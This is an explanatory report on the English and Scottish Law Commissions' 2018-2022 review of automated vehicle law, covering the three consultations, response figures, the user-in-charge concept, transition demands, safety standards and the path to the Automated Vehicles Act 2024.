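# The Law Commissions' joint review of automated vehicles, 2018 to 2022: the consultations and how the proposals changed

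## The commission, the three consultations and how responses were used

Between March 2018 and January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (the Commissions) jointly reviewed how the law of Great Britain should treat vehicles that can drive themselves. Parliament created both bodies in the Law Commissions Act 1965 to promote law reform. They work independently, but agree terms of reference with the part of government that wants the advice. They can only make recommendations, and ministers decide whether to legislate. The Commissions published three consultation papers, received 404 written responses and made 75 recommendations in a joint report of 26 January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on that report.

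### What the government asked for

The request came from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), which the UK government set up in July 2015 as a joint unit of the transport and business departments. CCAV made policy on self-driving vehicles and funded their development. In 2018 it was putting £250 million into research projects, and industry was matching that sum. In 2017 the government's industrial strategy had named the future of mobility as one of four "grand challenges", and the legal review was part of the reforms that followed.

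The government, which had commissioned the review, wanted automated vehicles on the road. The first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), explained that the Commissions had been asked only what regulation automation would need, not whether it was a desirable policy. Some respondents wanted the review to consider more basic questions. Living Streets Hackney, a London walking group, thought the aim should be to reduce and eventually end private ownership of motor vehicles, according to the full analysis of the first round, the Commissions' *Automated Vehicles* (2019). The terms of reference did not allow the Commissions to consider this.

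The task was also unusual because it was the first time a government had asked either Commission to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. Law reformers usually have a body of cases and complaints to work from. Regulating too early could stifle the technology, while waiting too long could get people hurt. The Commissions dealt with this partly by consulting three times. They also drafted loosely on purpose, and say in their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2022), that their scheme leaves more to the discretion of regulators and later policy makers than one would expect in a mature industry.

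CCAV asked the Law Commissions five questions. Who is the driver, or the responsible person, when a vehicle drives itself? How should the law divide civil and criminal responsibility when a human and a machine share control? What part should automated vehicles play in public transport and newer services such as on-demand travel and car sharing? Does the law need new offences for people who interfere with the vehicles? How will automation affect other road users, and what would protect them?

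The government kept responsibility for three subjects: data protection and privacy; theft, cybersecurity and hacking; and land use, which covers the provision of roads. The Commissions were to concentrate on passengers because freight has its own regulatory framework, but most of their final recommendations apply to any road vehicle, whatever it carries. The review's scope widened slightly over the four years. In 2018 the Commissions excluded vehicles that might travel on pavements, but by 2022 they read their remit as covering roads and "other public places", including pavements. They also addressed some aspects of data protection and cybersecurity because the new scheme could not work without them.

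The review needed both Law Commissions because England and Wales share one legal system and Scotland has another. Westminster keeps control of the main road traffic statutes, but the Scottish Parliament can legislate on delict (the Scottish law of civil wrongs) and on crimes outside road traffic legislation. The remit excluded Northern Ireland.

### The vocabulary the Commissions inherited

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, which means steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to it. Cruise control, even an advanced version that steers, does only part of this. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can do the whole task, which might be motorways only, one town, or any road when it is not snowing.

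SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everything a human driver could do, anywhere). At Level 2 and below, the technology assists a driver who must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system does all of the driving, and the person in the driving seat need not monitor the road. That person must still be ready to take over when the system requests it or when something on the vehicle evidently fails, so safety depends on someone who may have been reading emails. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their first paper, *Automated Vehicles*, repeats a nickname for Level 3, the "mushy middle". A Level 4 system does not depend on a person taking over. If nobody responds, it brings the vehicle to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

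These levels make a poor legal test. They are based on what the designer intended, and SAE accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. The Commissions also found that people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. The Commissions used the levels for discussion but tied none of their recommendations to them.

The Commissions also had an existing legal definition to work from. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the Secretary of State for Transport must keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. A listed vehicle is legally "driving itself" when it operates in a mode in which nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. If it causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly, and the victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. The government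 had indicated that it would list only vehicles able to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, meaning Level 4 and above. The 2018 definition applied only to civil liability. In their first paper the Commissions proposed using it in criminal law too, and much of the later argument about who counts as a driver arose from that proposal.

### Three rounds

| Round | Paper published | Subject | Written responses | Analysis published |
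|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 November 2018 | Safety assurance, civil and criminal liability, road rules | 178 | 19 June 2019 |
| Second | 16 October 2019 | Passenger services with no responsible person on board | 109 | May 2020 |
| Third | December 2020 | The whole regulatory framework | 117 | Summary 2 July 2021; full analysis 26 January 2022 |

The Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* project page wrongly dates the second consultation to October 2020, which is later than the May 2020 date it gives for the analysis of the responses. Alongside the written consultations, the Commissions held more than 350 meetings with individuals and organisations.

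The Commissions originally planned a three-year project, with a final report by March 2021. By June 2019 they were aiming for some time in 2021. The third consultation paper was promised for 2020 and came out that December, three months before the project was originally due to end, and people had to respond to it during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2021 the Commissions promised the report for the end of the year. They settled its terms on 8 December and published it in the last week of January 2022.

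### What a response was, and what the percentages count

The consultation papers mix two kinds of question. In a provisional proposal, the Commissions set out a reform they lean towards, give their reasons and ask whether people agree. In an open question, such as whether an automated vehicle may drive on the pavement, they only ask for views. The idea that an automated vehicle should normally carry a "user-in-charge", a person fit to drive who is not legally the driver while the system is engaged, began as a provisional proposal, and 79% agreed. High agreement with a proposal partly reflects how well the Commissions had argued for it.

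The consultations were open to anyone, and the Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19* lists Uber, Volvo and the London developer Wayve alongside the British Horse Society, Scotland's senior judges and a group of Sheffield law students. Manufacturers and developers sent 15% of the first round's responses, lawyers another 15%, private individuals 17%, and transport researchers, consultancies and professional bodies 18%. Disability groups sent 2%. The mix changed as the papers grew more technical. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021), which summarises the third round, shows that the industry share had risen to 20%, though this category by then included fleet operators. The share from individuals fell to 3% in the second round and recovered only to 8% in the third.

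Respondents chose whether to reply and which questions to answer, so a published percentage is usually a share of those who engaged with one question. For example, the 56% who supported letting vehicles mount the pavement for an ambulance were 70 of the 124 who addressed the point, or 39% of all 178 responses. Each response counts once, so the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents more than 800 companies, has the same weight in the tally as one individual. The figures do not include the meetings. The percentages show roughly where support and opposition lay among interested parties, but they do not measure public opinion, and the Commissions did not treat them as votes.

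The Commissions did not necessarily treat majority support as consensus. Of 115 respondents to a question about training data, 69 wanted someone to audit the datasets that developers use to train driving systems, and six said no. The Commissions nonetheless reported no consensus. Many of the 69 had qualified their support, 40 more had written about the difficulties without taking a side, and several developers and researchers had pointed out that an audit of the data reveals little about how the finished system behaves. The Commissions also reported no consensus on the publication of developers' ethics policies, which had 61% support. They said they would return to both subjects in the third round, but by July 2021 they were describing the ethics of automated decision-making as outside their terms of reference.

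On other questions, objections from a minority affected how the Commissions acted on the majority's view. Most respondents (84%) wanted a review of the criminal law on companies whose wrongdoing in developing a system leads to death or serious injury. Four manufacturers and developers opposed it, asking why a driving system should be treated differently from any other dangerous product. The Commissions agreed to the review but, noting the industry's fear for innovation, declined to say what its outcome would be. On the law of liability for defective software, 61% favoured a review, but the Commissions accepted the argument that it should cover all software and passed the matter to the government. The Commissions also replaced the second paper's separate licensing regime for passenger services, which they called HARPS, with a single scheme after many respondents found its distinctions too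 hard to apply.

### One question followed through: the rules of the road

The last substantive chapter of the first paper was about adapting the rules of the road for automated vehicles. The rules were written for people, who know that they sometimes have to make exceptions. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, gave the example of a driver who steers onto an empty pavement to avoid a child who has jumped into the road. Most drivers never have to think about that until it happens, but a developer has to think about it in advance. The Commissions asked how regulators and developers might work together on a "digital highway code", a precise version for machines of the Highway Code, the official British guide to road rules. They also asked whether an automated vehicle should be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within the margin that the police tolerate, or "edge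 through" a crowd of pedestrians, with some chance of injuring anyone who stood still.

Asked about mounting the pavement, 56% of respondents expressly accepted it to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. Supporters mostly argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed research centre, objected that swerving would very rarely be the best course on 30 mph urban streets. It added that hitting the kerb could make the vehicle harder to control and that the sensors might miss someone stepping out of a garden. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety observed that pedestrians, unlike the people in the car, have nothing around them to absorb a crash.

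The totals also don't show where opposing sides agreed. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed any sudden manoeuvre onto a pavement but accepted a slow one for an ambulance, provided the developer had first shown it was safe. Volvo suggested either including the pavement in the operational design domain or leaving it out, so that a car unable to handle the conflicts it would meet on the pavement stays off it. This may be the most useful answer.

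Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit, with about 60 of 123 saying never and a similar number allowing exceptions. Under police guidance, drivers generally face no enforcement up to 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Those who favoured some leeway gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry when a broken-down vehicle appears ahead in its lane. Opponents replied that the margin exists because measuring equipment is imprecise, and that manufacturers competing for customers would soon treat any tolerance as the real limit.

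The RAC, a motoring organisation, submitted a January 2019 poll of 2,201 of its members as part of a single consultation response. Of these members, 68% would let automated vehicles exceed the speed limit within the tolerance to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit and 85% in the interests of safety. The sample was far larger than the consultation's, but it covered only motorists, and the question also concerns pedestrians. The Commissions reported the poll prominently and concluded from it only that speed limits divide society.

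The third case provoked anger, and one respondent could not believe the Commissions were contemplating it. Around 60 of the 125 who answered strongly opposed it, and around 30 made some case in favour. The short version of the analysis, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), reports that "a majority" thought it was never acceptable, but the full count supports this only if milder objectors are counted with the strong ones. Charles Fox of the University of Lincoln, who studies how pedestrians and automated vehicles negotiate for space, made the best argument in favour. He reasoned that if people learn that a vehicle will always yield, they will take priority every time and it will never move, so there has to be some small but credible threat. Wayve also expected that city driving would need something of the kind. Others distinguished between creeping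 forward so that people make way and being prepared to touch them, a difference the question had blurred.

The Commissions proposed no rule, as they found none in these answers that they could adopt. In June 2019 they concluded that a digital highway code with precise rules for every instance "is not possible", since nobody can foresee every situation. They thought it just as unrealistic to make developers specify in advance how their systems would behave in every scenario. Regulators could set broad principles and keep talking to developers. The Commissions therefore encouraged the government to consider a forum on the Singapore model, a working group of developers and regulators under a respected independent chair. It would debate how existing rules apply to automated vehicles, encourage developers to interpret them consistently and explain to the public how a vehicle resolves a conflict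 between rules. It could also give guidance on vague terms in the Highway Code and suggest additions for when two automated vehicles meet and neither driver can wave the other through.

Some respondents had warned against this closeness. One asked whether regulators who rewrite rules with the industry might be captured by it, and John Parkin, a professor at the University of the West of England, thought manufacturers should bear the cost of showing that their vehicles can follow the existing rules. The Commissions responded that the group should report back to the public and to a wide range of interest groups. The proposal for a forum survived the third consultation and became Recommendation 31 of the joint report, in the chapter on the safety of vehicles already in use. The Commissions did not take the three hard cases further as proposals for fixed rules.

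### From report to statute

SCL's *UK government issues response to Law Commissions’ report on self-driving vehicles* (2022) reported that the government committed itself in August 2022 to a new legislative framework based on the recommendations. The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent in May 2024, and ministers are bringing it into force in stages. Part 5, which sets up permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026, along with section 93, which lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about their traffic measures. The civil sanctions for breaching the permit scheme and some procedural provisions were excepted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026), and are still to come. Part 1, the general scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles, was not part of the May commencement.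 Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 under ordinary private hire licences, with a legally responsible driver in each car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that no operator in the city had completed even the first stage of the permit process. A month later, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe.

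## When a vehicle counts as driving itself, and what the person in the driving seat must still do

The Commissions' scheme depended on distinguishing a car that helps a driver from a car that drives itself. Even with very good assistance, a driver must still watch the road, and can go to prison for causing a death by failing to. Once the car counts in law as driving itself, the person in the driving seat may read messages and is not legally responsible for its steering or speed.

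Level 3 systems were hard to classify because they do all the driving but may need a person to take over. In the first consultation, in 2018, 52% of respondents opposed any relaxation of distracted-driving law for systems that need human intervention to be safe, while manufacturers wanted to allow some other activities at the wheel.

### Why people make poor monitors

The Law Commissions began their case for a sharp line between driver assistance and self-driving with research on attention, set out in the summary of their third paper. People find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and the less they have to do, the more likely they are to become drowsy or distracted. After a run of trouble-free journeys, they become overconfident and rely on the machine even when told not to. A more capable system can therefore be more dangerous. Several commentators have described a dip in safety between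 helpful assistance and true self-driving, where the car seems to drive itself but cannot cope with common situations, and its only backup is a person who has stopped watching.

It would be unfair to tell people that they need not pay attention and then convict them for failing to notice something. The rules on distraction and blame therefore have to change at the same point. The change has to happen all at once, even though driving technology improves gradually, because a person is either expected to watch the road or not.

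This is a strong argument against using people as monitors. It is also awkward for the Commissions, because they were willing to let a car call a distracted person back to the controls. They relied on SAE's distinction between monitoring and being receptive. A receptive person can respond to a signal without watching for it, as people do with a fire alarm or a ringing telephone. That explains how a person would notice the signal, but not how soon they could then drive safely, and respondents pressed the Commissions hard on this.

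### The first real case: automated lane keeping

In June 2020 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle standards that many countries share, adopted a regulation on automated lane keeping systems. These steer a car and control its speed within one motorway lane. The first version of the regulation covered speeds up to 37 mph, so the systems were most obviously useful in traffic jams. When the system reaches its limits, it warns the person in the driving seat to take over. If they don't do so for at least ten seconds, the car slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

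The UK government asked that August whether such a car would be "driving itself" under the 2018 Act. It raised three situations that the regulation did not specifically address: a police car signalling the vehicle to pull over, a light collision with a motorcyclist that the sensors might miss, and temporary speed limits shown on overhead gantries. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders replied that the person in the driving seat should stay vigilant for "extraordinary external conditions". It thought the force of the braking in an unavoidable light collision should get that person's attention.

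The Commissions inferred that some of these systems might rely on a person to notice things without any warning. Such a system could satisfy the UN regulation without being self-driving in any sense that justified changing the criminal law. Their joint report therefore treated approval and authorisation as separate decisions. Approval under the regulation would let the car onto the market, but the person in the driving seat would remain an ordinary driver unless a British authority also authorised the feature as self-driving. Mercedes obtained the first approval for a lane keeping system from the German authority in December 2021, a month before the joint report came out.

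### The 2020 test and the two main disputes

In December 2020 the Commissions proposed that a vehicle should not count as self-driving if a person needs to monitor the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The person could still have to respond to a "transition demand", the system's call to take over within a set time. When making the demand, the system would have to switch off any unrelated screen, give signals the person could see, hear and feel, and leave enough time to regain awareness of the traffic. The vehicle would have to be safe enough even if the person responded to nothing except a transition demand.

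The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's full analysis of the answers, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), gives 84 respondents, of whom 50 said yes, six said no and 30 chose "other", although these counts add up to 86. Few respondents rejected the idea that self-driving means no monitoring, and most concerns were about the transition demand.

Twenty-eight respondents were concerned about how long drivers take to regain awareness. Before the consultation, the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a vehicle research centre, had cited three studies suggesting that drivers may need 15 to 40 seconds to become fully aware of traffic conditions. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, used the Commissions' own premise about attention against them. It argued that nobody could regain full awareness in ten seconds without already watching the road to some extent, and that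 a system with such a short warning should be classed as driver assistance. Others expected the time needed to vary with the weather, the person and what that person had been doing. The Urban Transport Group added that people who rarely drive may lose the skill they need to take over.

The Commissions accepted that they could not set a fixed time for taking back control. A literature review published by the Department for Transport in April 2021 had found some support for ten seconds but no single accepted time. Under the final scheme, the company behind the vehicle must show why its chosen period is long enough, and the authorisation authority must assess that claim. Given the evidence, this was probably the only honest approach, but it means that no one can tell from the legal test alone whether a system that allows ten seconds would pass.

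Respondents also disagreed about what the car must do if nobody takes over. A substantial minority, including Cycling UK, Transport for London, the RAC Foundation and several insurers, wanted the car at least to leave the flow of traffic before stopping. The RAC Foundation suggested that a car on a motorway should drive on to the next exit or service area. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, went further and thought a person should take over only after the car had reached safety. AXA UK feared that accepting Level 3 cars as automated would entrench misconceptions about what they can do.

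The Commissions thought this was too much to require. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, and official advice to a driver who cannot leave the motorway or reach a refuge is to move into the left-hand lane and put the hazard lights on. They also found that the phrase "minimal risk condition", which many respondents treated as the mark of a safe Level 4 system, did not settle the argument because, under SAE's definition, it can include stopping in the vehicle's current path.

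The objections still changed the test. The 2020 list of requirements for a transition demand did not cover what would happen if the person ignored it. Recommendation 2 of the joint report adds a requirement to sufficiently mitigate the risk of injury or damage in that event. The Commissions expected at least a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing, and regulators could demand more. Companies would also have to disclose how often users were likely to fail to take over. A stop in a live lane could still pass the test, so the minority did not get the rule it wanted.

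### A blow-out, a siren and a flood

SAE gives a burst tyre as an example of something a Level 3 user should deal with unprompted. It expects the user to feel the car handling badly, switch on the hazard lights and steer to the side of the road. The Commissions pointed out that even attentive drivers often get this wrong, typically by braking hard. They cited 612 deaths in the US in 2019 in incidents involving blow-outs. A user who is busy with an email when the car goes out of control seems unlikely to do better.

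German law lets the driver look away but requires them to stay ready to perceive. The driver must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system is outside its proper conditions. Examples given in the upper house of parliament's debate on the rule included important road signs and bad weather. A person absorbed in something else may not see a sign or notice that the car has disobeyed it.

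France requires the person to take over immediately in response to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. A siren is designed to attract attention, but someone who has impaired hearing or is playing loud music may miss it. About one in six people in the UK have hearing loss, which does not bar them from driving a car. A rule that depended on hearing would exclude some drivers from a technology that could help them. For the same reason, the Commissions insisted that transition demands include a signal people can feel, such as a vibration.

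The Commissions objected generally that these categories were based on the machines' limitations, without evidence of what distracted people could do. Manufacturers could keep extending the categories and blame users for the system's failures. Under the joint report's rule, a feature does not count as self-driving if it relies on a person to respond to outside events without a transition demand.

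The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain in their summary of the joint report that an early system need not be able to drive through a flood, for example, but must detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for and then either issue a transition demand or reach a safe stop. The system need not allow for a meteor strike. People on board must still use common sense. The motor manufacturers' society gave the example of a small fire in the cabin, and the Commissions agreed that those on board should deal with it, since putting out a fire is not part of driving.

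The result matches none of SAE's levels. The vehicle must do more than at Level 3, because the user does not have to notice an evident fault. It may have to do less than at Level 4, because a regulator may accept the user's response to a transition demand as part of the case for safety.

### The user-in-charge

In 2018 the Commissions proposed the term "user-in-charge" for the person in the driving seat while a vehicle drives itself. The proposal had wide support, but many respondents wanted more detail. In the full third paper, the Commissions defined a user-in-charge as a human with access to the controls who is either in the vehicle or in direct sight of it. They included people in direct sight to allow for features such as a car that parks itself while its user stands nearby.

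Of 79 respondents, 37 agreed with the proposal, 38 answered "other" and four disagreed. Most of the reservations concerned direct sight. Burges Salmon, a law firm, observed that seeing a vehicle is different from seeing the path ahead of it. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, doubted that being close enough to read the number plate meant someone could regain control. The motor manufacturers' society could not think of a feature that needed the extension. A person using remote-control parking is still a driver, and automated valet parking does not need the user to watch.

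The Commissions dropped the proposal to include people outside the vehicle. They accepted that people who have left a car turn away and do other things, and that a phone alert cannot replace the full set of warnings inside. The final definition covers only an individual who is in the vehicle and in a position to operate the controls while an authorised feature of this kind is engaged.

A user-in-charge must be licensed, sober and otherwise fit to drive, because the car may hand over the driving. While the system is engaged, the user is immune from offences and civil penalties that arise from the driving itself. DAC Beachcroft supported this, arguing that people who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road anyway, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Cycling Scotland, one of the few objectors, thought the immunity would do little to reduce dangerous behaviour.

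The joint report divides responsibilities roughly as follows.

| Subject | The user-in-charge is immune | The user-in-charge remains responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and road rules | Dangerous or careless driving, speeding, running a red light | Holding a licence, being sober and fit to drive |
| Route | Driving in a bus lane or the wrong way along a one-way street | Paying tolls and congestion charges |
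| After a collision | Failing to stop | Exchanging details and reporting to the police |
| Stopping and parking | Stopping in the wrong place during the journey | Checking that the vehicle is legally parked before leaving it |
| Vehicle and contents | | Insurance, roadworthiness, secure loads, children's seat belts |

A driver who sets off with an obviously insecure load can currently be guilty of dangerous driving, and of causing death by dangerous driving if the load falls and kills someone. The Commissions wanted to tell users-in-charge plainly that they could not commit those offences while the system drove. They therefore recommended a new offence of using a vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, with similar penalties.

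French law grants a similar immunity only if the person followed the system's terms of use when switching it on. Some British respondents wanted the same condition. The Commissions rejected it because manufacturers could then write ever longer terms and leave the user to decide whether rain was moderate or heavy. They thought the system should not switch on if the rain is too heavy. Users would lose the immunity only if they deliberately interfered with the system, such as by putting a weight on the seat to imitate a person or warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer.

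### Handover, screens and sleep

The immunity ends when the user takes control or when the transition period runs out, whichever comes first. Someone who ignores the transition demand on a motorway could then be guilty of stopping unnecessarily in a live lane, even though the automated system stopped the car. If the car instead parks itself legally at the roadside, the user commits no offence.

Only 44 of 80 respondents supported this arrangement. Kennedys, a law firm, thought it very regrettable to make a person criminally culpable because the car's fallback was worse than a human driver's. Another firm, BLM, would have delayed the user's liability until the car had finished its manoeuvre or the user had resumed driving. The Commissions kept their proposal because safety would at first depend on people responding. This is in some tension with their complaint that users could be blamed for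 the machine's limits under other countries' rules. Their defence has to be that this user received a clear warning and enough time, which depends heavily on the length of the transition period, and that was still unresolved.

Respondents persuaded the Law Commissions to widen the defence for users who take over after the car has already made a mistake, such as turning the wrong way into a one-way street. The 2020 proposal gave a defence only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council and others thought this too strict for someone who had just looked up from another activity. The final version gives users a defence if they drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful, competent driver in that situation.

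The Commissions did not recommend a special rule for users who have a heart attack or stroke. They agreed that the existing law on medical emergencies was unsatisfactory, especially in England and Wales, where a diabetic who loses control after failing to take insulin may have to plead insanity. But they thought any reform should cover all drivers.

The Commissions recommended that the Highway Code list suitable and unsuitable activities for the time before a handover, and that the law forbid a few outright. A user-in-charge could watch a built-in screen if it switched off at the start of a transition demand. Using a hand-held phone would remain illegal, as would sleeping. The Commissions called this a cautious start, and ministers could relax the bans by regulation as evidence accumulated.

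### Why marketing became a criminal matter

None of this protects anyone if drivers believe that an ordinary assistance system drives itself. In the first consultation, 109 of 121 respondents supported banning unauthorised automated driving systems, as did 65 of 76 in the third. But an automated driving system is by definition capable of the whole driving task, so a ban would have missed the systems that most worried the Commissions, which only seemed capable of it. The Commissions therefore decided to prohibit creating the false impression that a system can drive itself.

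The motor manufacturers' society thought existing law was adequate, but the Commissions reviewed it and found it cumbersome and uncertain for this purpose. Consumer law is mainly concerned with whether a practice would affect a reasonably careful customer's decision, such as whether to buy a car. But a misled driver may have borrowed the car rather than bought it, and the person who gets hurt may be a passing cyclist.

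The Law Commissions recommended two offences because neither would be enough alone. One would ban businesses from using the terms "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle" for unauthorised driving technology on public roads. A disclaimer telling drivers to stay alert would be no defence. A van hire firm could still advertise "self-drive" vans, since everyone understands that the customer drives. A list of banned words is easy to apply, but businesses could easily avoid it, so the other offence would cover any commercial practice likely to confuse licensed drivers about whether they need to monitor the technology. This could include a name such as "autopilot", or an insurance advertisement showing someone ignoring the road in an unauthorised car.

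The test of confusion, taken from the rules protecting Scotch whisky, is whether real members of the public are likely to be confused. The manufacturers' society feared that dropping the usual "prudent person" standard would excuse irresponsible drivers. The Commissions replied that the driver would remain fully liable whatever happened to the company.

### The line in the 2024 Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates both marketing offences, but leaves ministers to choose the protected terms by regulation. It keeps the Commissions' basic test for self-driving but words it differently. A vehicle satisfies the test if it is designed to travel autonomously using a particular feature and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

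That last phrase makes clear which kind of monitoring matters. A car does not go back to being a driver assistance system because someone watches the road out of interest. In the third consultation, several developers had similarly distinguished between watching in order to step in during an emergency and being available to respond to an alert.

The Act defines the user-in-charge as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. That person has immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, but loses it if they do not respond before a transition period ends.

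## How safe a vehicle must be, and what its maker answers for

A feature counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely with nobody watching the road. Driving always carries some risk, and Mobileye pointed out to the Commissions that the safest vehicle is one that stays in the garage. So someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and who would be responsible when a vehicle hurt somebody.

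### Three standards, none with a majority

The third consultation paper offered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The first is the most demanding, because competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents. The average takes in everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified.

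Of the 89 responses the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission counted, 24 favoured the average driver as the safety standard, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver without a fault accident. The other 38 respondents adapted one of these options or suggested something else.

The main argument for the lowest standard is that putting vehicles on the road early, even if they are only 5% to 10% safer than human drivers, saves some lives at once and lets the technology improve with use. Five AI, a British developer, warned that too high a standard at the outset would be impossible to reach, let alone prove. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at 5% and asking for another 5% every other year. But the Institute of Highway Engineers argued that the industry had promised a big saving in casualties and should be held to a cut of at least 75%.

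The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their joint report sets out three arguments made by those who wanted vehicles to be much safer. One was that the public does not simply accept deaths caused by bad driving. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If the standard were only slightly better than average, an automated vehicle could occasionally crash in the way a drunk driver does, and the authorities would have to treat the crash as an acceptable part of automated driving. This argument concerns public acceptance and does not show that a higher standard would save more lives. But if the public rejected the vehicles, their early safety benefits would be lost too.

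Another argument was about which vehicles automated vehicles should be compared with. Buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and motorways are safer per mile than other roads. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted a comparison with cars that have the best driver assistance. The choice matters even if the only concern is the number of deaths, because an automated bus could be 10% safer than the average vehicle and still kill more people than the bus it replaced.

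The third argument was about who bears the remaining risk. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured, against 575 car occupants. A vehicle that protected its passengers very well could reduce total casualties while making the roads more dangerous for people outside it. The Commissions had found a precedent in the first air bags, which saved many lives but endangered small women, children and older people because of how manufacturers had developed them.

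### Why ministers were to choose

Nobody in the consultations argued that the economic or social benefits of automation would justify more road injuries. The Commissions therefore treated some improvement on human driving as the minimum. They thought elected politicians should decide how much more to demand, because that depended on which risks the public would accept. The Faculty of Advocates agreed, calling this "quintessentially a policy decision". Several respondents added that ministers should set the general standard but keep out of decisions about individual vehicles.

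Recommendation 6 would require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a measurable safety standard that includes a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain. The choice of country matters because some American states and EU countries have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver there and still be more dangerous than the average driver in Britain.

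Measuring a vehicle's safety before deployment is close to impossible. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that automated vehicles would have to cover billions of miles before anyone could be statistically confident that their fatality rate was 20% below the US average. By January 2020 Waymo's vehicles had covered about 20 million miles on public roads. Until deployment, the standard could therefore only guide a regulator's judgement about test results and known risks. It would mainly be used afterwards, when regulators could compare the vehicles' record on the road with that of human drivers.

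The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the Commissions' minimum. It requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The first of these aims was the option that had narrowly come second.

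The statement of safety principles has taken longer. The government was still seeking evidence in 2025 on how to describe the standard and measure performance, according to *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps*. On 17 June 2026, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) announced a consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft contained ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. CMS expected the authorisation scheme to be working in the second half of 2027.

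Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reported that the government had decided that cyber resilience, explainability and driving without human monitoring did not need their own principles. The government also published research into what the public understands by "careful and competent" driving, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. Until the government settles what this phrase in the Act means, developers have a general aim but no numerical target.

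### Approval, authorisation and regulation in use

In 2018 the Commissions proposed a fairly small national scheme for automated driving systems added to registered vehicles or fitted to vehicles built in limited numbers. Most respondents supported it. At the end of 2020 Britain left the EU's vehicle approval system and gained more control over its own, so the third consultation paper proposed a two-stage scheme for every automated vehicle.

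The first step is approval, which is mostly technical. A manufacturer can seek approval for its automated system under a United Nations regulation or, where none covers the technology, under a new British scheme. The whole vehicle then needs British approval before it can go on sale. Wayve wanted the national route because waiting for international agreement could delay early services. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham cautioned against moving too far from other countries' standards, since Britain also builds cars for export.

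At the authorisation stage, the authority decides whether the approved vehicle may legally drive itself on British roads. It looks at each feature separately, because one car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that does not. The applicant must submit a safety case, which sets out claims about the vehicle's safety, the evidence for them and an argument connecting the two. The applicant must also assess whether the vehicle could treat people unequally, for example because its developers did too little testing around wheelchairs.

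The Commissions originally thought a feature that failed authorisation might be used as driver assistance instead. Respondents had strong misgivings. A feature designed to work without a driver may not be safe with one, and the vehicle might not have a steering wheel. In the final scheme, a refusal means only that the vehicle may not drive itself.

A vehicle that passed could still become unsafe or illegal as its software and the roads changed. The Highway Code changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019. The Commissions therefore proposed a regulator for vehicles in use, and 56 of 63 respondents agreed and none disagreed. This regulator would compare automated with conventional driving, investigate traffic offences and make companies explain their vehicles clearly to users.

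Respondents were less sure whether the body that authorises vehicles should also monitor them. Of 63 respondents, 29 supported separate bodies and 15 preferred a single one. The National Engineering Policy Centre feared that the pressures of approval work would compromise safety monitoring. The Bar Council said that Britain had too few specialists to divide between two organisations, and that both might overlook some problems.

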